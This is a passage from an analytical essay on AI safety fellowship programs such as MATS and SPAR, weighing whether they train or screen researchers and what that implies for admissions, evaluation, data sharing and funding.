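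Together, the studies make it quite plausible that a short program can change the careers of people who were already good. They are weaker evidence of how much AI safety fellowships do so, because Dutch grants and tenure decisions belong to large, established professions, while a fellow's first job may depend on one team's hiring plans at the time.

### Comparing SPAR with MATS

Kidd has suggested tracking alumni of several programs over time, including MATS, SPAR and ERA. He would bet that the average SPAR participant has significantly less research impact than the average MATS fellow, though he acknowledges there may be many confounding factors. SPAR had accepted about 300 people in its latest round, roughly three times as many as MATS.

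MATS fellows would probably do better afterwards than SPAR fellows, but that would not show that MATS trains people better, because MATS also selects more strictly, pays its fellows and has them full time. A fairer study would take people who applied to both programs in the same season and compare those whom MATS narrowly accepted with those whom it narrowly rejected and who then joined SPAR. The gap between the two groups would measure what MATS adds for someone whose alternative is SPAR. A donor choosing between the programs would want to know that gap divided by the difference in cost.

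Programs could also agree to randomly assign some willing applicants to one or the other. Many applicants would refuse, because a student who can spare ten hours a week cannot move to Berkeley, and someone hoping for a stipend would not risk losing it. Applicants who narrowly miss admission to one program often join another, so every study of this kind compares a fellowship with the next best option, not with doing nothing.

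### Objections to running these studies

Kidd objects to a lottery mainly on grounds of urgency. Because he expects artificial general intelligence soon, he thinks every cohort counts and that choosing slightly worse fellows could waste the best mentors' time. He describes the mood at MATS as a "wartime mentality".

A small lottery, however, would lower fellows' expected performance only slightly. If scores for MATS's 2,203 applicants had a validity of 0.5, and 30 places were filled by lottery from 60 candidates, the expected performance of those 30 fellows would be about 0.03 standard deviations lower than if they had been chosen by score. The other 96 fellows would be the same people. A retrospective study would affect selection even less, since it uses decisions that programs have already made, and the auditor argues that urgency is a reason to prefer it.

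Mentors are a more serious obstacle. Kidd calls them the main client of MATS. They are unpaid, and MATS cannot make them work with someone they do not want, so a lottery would have to be voluntary. A mentor who could not decide between two candidates for her last place might let MATS toss a coin. MATS has about 100 mentors in a cohort, so if half of them each offered one such pair, two cohorts would supply 100 winners and 100 losers. Mentors with strong preferences would not take part, so the result would not apply to their fellows.

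Admission scores are so noisy that luck already decides many close cases, although programs don't announce this. Some people still think it unfair to leave a career to chance, especially if a lottery among applicants with similar scores could reject the best one. Telling applicants about the lottery in advance would be more honest, and a certificate would give those who lose something to show for their effort. The case against a lottery would be much stronger if it included applicants whom everyone agreed were outstanding.

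Results also take a long time. Kidd says the most important outcomes, such as new organizations and leading roles, typically appear 6 to 18 months after MATS. The *MATS summer 2023 postmortem* remarks that it takes 3 to 12 months before anyone can judge a fellow's research and career. Publications are slow too. MATS found at least one publication for 37 of the 46 alumni in part of its seventh cohort, but for only 12 of the 87 in its ninth, who had finished about six months before MATS checked.

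This delay is a much smaller problem for a retrospective study than for a new lottery, because people who applied in 2023 or 2024 have had time to find jobs. But they applied to an older and smaller program. Researchers should also check outcomes at several dates. If 60 percent of fellows and 40 percent of near misses have safety jobs after one year, but 75 and 70 percent do after three, the program mostly helped fellows get those jobs sooner. As a quicker measure, Kidd suggests having experts assess what fellows have produced by the end of the program. Near misses would have to produce something comparable, so the study would again need a common task.

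Studies near the cutoff also leave out the strongest fellows, who may account for much of a program's impact. An estimate at the cutoff gives a donor good evidence about whether to expand a program from 120 fellows to 150, since the new fellows would resemble today's near misses, but weaker evidence about whether the program should exist. To study the strongest applicants, researchers could compare fellows with applicants who turned down an offer, although people who decline often already have a better offer.

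A program could easily manipulate a retrospective study by publishing it only if the result was flattering, or by adjusting the definition of a safety job until it was. Publicly registering the outcome and the analysis before anyone opens the data would prevent this. The people who classify each career should not know who had been a fellow. Programs collected applicants' scores to choose fellows, so they may need applicants' consent, or a documented legal justification, before using the scores for research. Adding a consent question to the next application form would take a few minutes.

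## What each view implies for program design

Programs have to choose their next fellows long before any of these studies could produce results. The right design depends partly on whether programs mainly train people or screen them, although the two views imply the same choices more often than one might expect.

### The strongest applicants or those who would gain most

Suppose a fellowship has two places and four applicants. The invented figures below show how much useful research each would produce in a year.

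| Applicant | Without the fellowship | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with several safety papers | 10 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Engineer who already works on safety | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Physicist new to AI | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Recent graduate | 3 | 5 | 2 |

If the program admits the two strongest applicants, its alumni produce 19.5 units a year, of which the fellowship adds 1.5. If it admits the two who would gain most, its alumni produce 14 units, of which the fellowship adds 5. Admitting the strongest applicants therefore makes the alumni list more impressive but provides less than a third of the benefit.

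A program that mainly trains researchers should admit the applicants who would improve the most. These are also the strongest applicants only if training multiplies ability instead of filling gaps. For example, if the fellowship raised everyone's output by 20 percent, a strong applicant who produces 10 units would gain 2, while a graduate who produces 3 would gain 0.6.

Employers learn the most from a screening program when it admits people they are unsure of, rather than the strongest applicants. Suppose an excellent hire adds 10 units of value to a team and a poor one subtracts 5 through wasted supervision. Employers will hire someone with a 90 percent chance of being excellent even without a fellowship, for an expected gain of 8.5 units, and knowing for certain whether that person is excellent would raise the gain only to 9. They will turn down someone with a 30 percent chance, because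 they would expect to lose half a unit. If they could learn from a fellowship which of these doubtful candidates were excellent, each place given to one would add 3 units on average.

Programs may still prefer strength because it is easier to measure. MATS's scoring formula penalizes people from distant fields, such as the physicist. A training program should drop that penalty, and a screening program probably should too, because employers know little about how such people would do in safety research.

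Mentors also want fellows who can contribute quickly, so a program that admits the applicants who would gain most would have to provide more of the help itself. Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that runs SPAR, plans to hire research managers for SPAR to support less experienced mentors. A program meant to both train and screen could also give applicants a short lesson and test them before and after, as the temporary help agencies Autor studied did. Each applicant's improvement would be a rough measure of how much they might gain from the program.

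### A fixed number of places or a fixed bar

On the screening view, it is better to admit everyone who meets a fixed standard, even if some places stay empty, than to admit the same number of people each year. If a program always fills exactly 75 places, and 60 applicants meet its standard one year and 90 the next, it admits 15 people below the standard in the first year and rejects 15 who meet it in the second. Employers who rely on the program's name cannot tell in which year it admitted weaker applicants.

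On the training view, leaving a place empty is a waste if an applicant just below the bar would gain enough from it to justify the money and the mentor's time.

SPAR can grow more easily because it is remote and pays no stipend. Kairos received 6,000 applications for SPAR's latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept well over 500 people. It says the number of strong applicants has also risen, though more slowly. Having more strong applicants is a good reason to expand a training program, but an employer can't tell from these numbers whether SPAR's standard has stayed the same.

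A program that both trains and screens researchers could admit as many people as it can supervise, then certify only those who meet a fixed standard at the end. The certificate would mean the same thing even if admissions became less strict.

### Longer observation or four-week trials

Employers have asked for both. Besides the complaints about three-month projects, some organizations suggested four-week trials to MATS Research that could screen four to five times as many people. Only three such trials fit into a twelve-week program, so the rest of the increase would have to come from taking more people at once, unless the comparison was with a longer program such as Anthropic's.

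Screening more people can make up for knowing less about each of them. If employers want to hire 20 people, they could watch 100 candidates for twelve weeks and judge them with a validity of 0.7, or watch 400 equally able candidates for four weeks with a validity of 0.5. Either way, their hires would be about 1.0 standard deviation better than the average candidate. If four weeks gave a validity of only 0.4, the short trials would do worse, at about 0.8. They would also do worse if the program had to admit much weaker applicants to reach 400.

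On the training view, four-week trials are much less attractive. A month may be enough to learn technical tools, but it is hardly enough to choose a research question, discover that it was a bad one and choose another. MATS Research accepts that the trials would produce less research.

Short in-person trials would also favor students and people with savings. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, by a former MATS fellow, describes resigning from a job and giving up a flat in South Africa to attend MATS. Few people would do that for a four-week trial that might lead to nothing.

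A program can run in stages instead of choosing one length for everyone. For summer 2026, Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies how AI models work internally, planned a five-week online phase for about 32 people, some of whom would continue into the full program, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025). Those who left after five weeks could still have learned something, and Nanda would have seen how fast people improved before committing to months of supervision.

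### Courses, codebases and projects

A training program should teach whatever its fellows lack. A physicist may need a month of machine-learning exercises, while a safety engineer needs none. Since ARENA already teaches this material, a fellowship could send people there first instead of building its own course. A screening program needs fewer lessons and benefits more from giving fellows the same tasks, because employers will struggle to compare a modest result on a hard project with a good result on an easy one.

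Working in a large production codebase would help with both training and screening. Employers told MATS Research that they want people who can quickly find their way around such a codebase and who can match the care they take in writing code to how long it has to last. MATS Research suggests giving fellows access to shared computing clusters and large codebases, where they would submit changes for others to review. Unlike a paper with eight authors, this would also leave a record of what each fellow did.

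However, companies may not want to show outsiders their real code, and a fellow would learn less from an imitation. The organizations interviewed also expect to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years, so building a whole fellowship around this skill would be risky. In policy, MATS Research recommends placing fellows in congressional offices, think tanks or government agencies, which it considers far more valuable than a policy project done in isolation.

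Fellows need a project of their own to practice choosing what to work on. A mentor can also make the project useful for screening by helping a lot at the start and much less towards the end. The fellow learns from the early help, and the last few weeks show whether she can manage without it.

### What mentors pass on

On the screening view, the mentor's judgment is a program's most valuable output, but it often reaches employers only as an informal recommendation. MATS Research proposes that every fellow leave with a structured evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence.

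MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports a halo effect in mentors' scores, so an employer who received all four of a mentor's current scores would mostly be getting one opinion, even though the scores have separate headings.

Asking mentors specific questions might produce more information. A mentor could describe what the fellow did when an experiment failed, or say how many of their previous fellows needed less help. During admissions, MATS already sends referees a form with its own questions and tells them they don't need to prepare a letter. It could send mentors a similar form at the end of the fellowship.

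If a fellowship is meant to train researchers, fellows need evaluations more than employers do, and they need them early enough to act on them. If the program also screens fellows for employers, and anything they tell their mentors may be reported to those employers, they have a reason to hide what they do not understand. To avoid this, a research manager could coach fellows in confidence while mentors report only on the work of the final weeks.

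### What one round costs in time

The table estimates how long applicants and reviewers spent on MATS's summer 2026 round. The number of people at most stages comes from MATS, and about 394 people took the research-taste test. The number of applications to streams is calculated from MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?*, which groups applicants by how many streams they chose. According to *Applying to MATS*, most people finished the first form in one to two hours. All the other times are guesses.

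| Step | Number | Time per applicant or application | Applicants' hours | Reviewing time for each | Reviewers' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First form | 2,203 people | 1.5 hours | 3,300 | 5 minutes | 180 |
| Further materials | 1,991 people | 1 hour | 2,000 | 5 minutes | 170 |
| Applications to streams | 8,900 applications | 30 minutes | 4,450 | 5 minutes | 740 |
| Research-taste test | 394 people | 2 hours | 790 | 10 minutes | 70 |
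| Work tests and interviews | 519 people | 4 hours | 2,080 | 1 hour | 520 |
| Total | | | about 12,600 | | about 1,700 |

Together, applicants spent about 100 hours for every offer MATS made, roughly a fifth of the 480 hours a fellow works in the main phase. Reviewers spent only about 13 hours per offer because a language model did most of the early scoring.

The least certain figure is the time each stream application takes. If each took an hour, the applicants' total would be about 17,000 hours. The number of applications may also be too high, because it covers 1,059 people, while only 804 reached this stage according to MATS's stage-by-stage count. At the same average per person, 804 people would have sent about 6,700 applications.

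Mentors ranked 5.5 percent of the people who applied to one or two streams and about 30 percent of those who applied to 16 to 20. MATS concludes that strong candidates apply to more streams and that the extra applications make little difference. But in its own statistical model, which includes both the number of streams and the composite score, the number of streams has more weight.

If extra applications do help, applicants are partly competing to send the most, the kind of waste Spence warned about. Limiting each applicant to ten streams would have removed about 2,300 of the 8,900 applications, saving applicants roughly 1,150 hours and reviewers 190. A gentler alternative, used in medical training in the United States, is to let applicants tell a few programs that they are especially interested. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Transcript ask expert about transforming residency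 application process* reports the first fall in average applications after this and several other changes.

MATS could also shorten its tests. The two parts of the research-taste test had a correlation of about 0.64, and MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses* suggests keeping only one. This would save time, but at that correlation the parts could still measure somewhat different things.

Bad timing causes further problems that the table leaves out. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* points out that spending 20 minutes on each of ten mentors takes more than three hours before the applicant has answered a question. When several programs set deadlines for the same weekend, even good candidates submit worse work, and the programs select people with free time.

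### Telling near misses that they met the bar

Assessing applicants produces information about more than 2,000 people, but employers usually learn only which 126 were accepted. On the screening view, most of the value of the other assessments is lost. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek suggests telling applicants when they met the standard and were rejected only for lack of places. Other programs could then invite them straight to an interview.

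The former MATS fellow proposes that programs write letters for rejected applicants, but only for those they would recommend. Each letter would describe the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, give the reason for the rejection and name someone to contact. At half an hour each, letters for the 63 people on MATS's waiting list would take about 32 hours, or 2 percent of the reviewers' total time. But a letter is useful only if other programs act on it, and the former fellow thinks only large programs such as MATS, Astra and Anthropic's could establish the practice.

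British medical training already does something similar. Applicants on the reserve list who met the standard can receive offers for newly available posts without reapplying, according to NHS England's *Important update 2026 medical specialty recruitment* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that recommendations may change who gets in without improving the choice. In MATS's data, applicants with a reference from an AI safety organization were more likely to be selected. But once reviewers' scores were taken into account, the type of referee added almost nothing to predictions of how mentors would rate a fellow. The analysis covered only who the referees were, so a detailed letter could still be more useful.

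On the training view, rejected applicants mainly need to know what to learn next. ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter for different kinds of applicant, including overqualified people who could teach instead. Horizon's career accelerator pays for its best rejected applicants to attend a workshop in Washington. Detailed feedback can make screening less reliable, because people may learn to pass the next test without becoming better researchers. Programs can reduce this risk by explaining which skill an answer lacked and changing the question each time.

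### Sharing applications, and sharing mistakes

Some programs already reuse each other's assessments. Astra, a Constellation fellowship, accepted the coding score and references from MATS applications, which saved one applicant about two hours of testing (*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* lists the hours for each program). But any weakness in MATS's coding test then also affects whom Astra selects.

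Kairos wants to make sharing candidates routine through Talent Commons, its new database of program participants and job applicants. Kairos' job advertisement *Head of Talent Operations* gives MATS, GovAI and Horizon as examples of programs that could use the database to refer promising people. Kairos is testing it with several organizations in the United States and hopes it will become the standard place to look for candidates. The database might later support a single application for many programs.

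This could save many of the hours in the table, but it would also make programs' decisions less independent. Suppose a strong applicant has a 20 percent chance at each of five programs. If they judge her separately, her chance of at least one offer is 67 percent, but it falls to 20 percent if all five rely on the same score.

MATS made no offer to the applicant who reused the coding score, but Astra and ERA did. SPAR sent the applicant a rejection by mistake, even though two of its mentors wanted to work with them, and corrected it after those mentors got in touch. A shared record of the two rejections might have discouraged the other programs from making offers.

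Programs also use terms like "strong researcher" differently. One panel may mean someone with publications, and another may mean someone who codes quickly. Sharing the work itself, such as a test answer or a research proposal, would be safer than sharing a verdict on it. Programs could also delete old results, since people improve, and keep rejections out of the database.

Kairos says it will include people only with their consent and let them see their profiles, add to them or leave at any time. These are good protections, but consent means less if most employers search the database and people who left would lose job offers. Leaving also does not undo what hiring managers have already learned from a profile. In a field this small, people may recognize a candidate even from an anonymous profile.

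### Who should pay

If fellowships mainly screen candidates, employers receive much of the benefit and could pay for it. At Kidd's figure of $40,800 for each additional MATS fellow, 100 fellows cost about $4.1 million. If employers hired 60 of them, a fee of $68,000 per hire would cover the cost. Anthropic already spends roughly five times as much for each person it hires from its own fellowship, although it also gets their research.

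Charging employers a fee for each hire would give the program a reason to steer fellows towards companies that can afford it and away from joining small nonprofits or starting something new. If the same donor funded both the program and the nonprofit hiring a fellow, the fee would just move the donor's money from the nonprofit to the program. AI companies could instead make a fixed annual contribution, but each would be tempted to let the others pay.

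If fellowships mainly train researchers, employers have less reason to fund the programs, because fellows can take their skills to other employers. Donors have a stronger case for paying, provided that fellows could not have learned the same skills elsewhere and go on to use them in safety work. A donor could lend fellows part of the cost and forgive the loans of those who stay in the field, though someone would have to decide which jobs at an AI company count as safety work.

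Employers and donors can split the costs of a program that both trains and screens researchers. An employer that wants a four-week trial in its own codebase should pay for it, since the results will be less useful to anyone else. Donors should pay for general training and for evaluations that the whole field can use. Coefficient Giving has given Kairos $50 million over two years, which will support SPAR's training as well as Talent Commons.

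Kairos is now more eager to support people early in their careers because it believes the most promising of them start having an impact within 5 to 9 months, rather than the 1 to 3 years it used to expect. This makes early-career programs more attractive to donors who expect powerful AI soon. But Kairos attributes the shorter time mainly to people's growing sense of urgency, so the change is not evidence that its programs now train people faster.

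Donors should also ask what each part of the budget is for. For January 2027, MATS offers fellows on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing, two and a half times their stipend. Showing an employer that someone is a good researcher may take much less computing. The full amount makes more sense if fellows need to run large experiments to learn, or if the donor would have paid for the research anyway.
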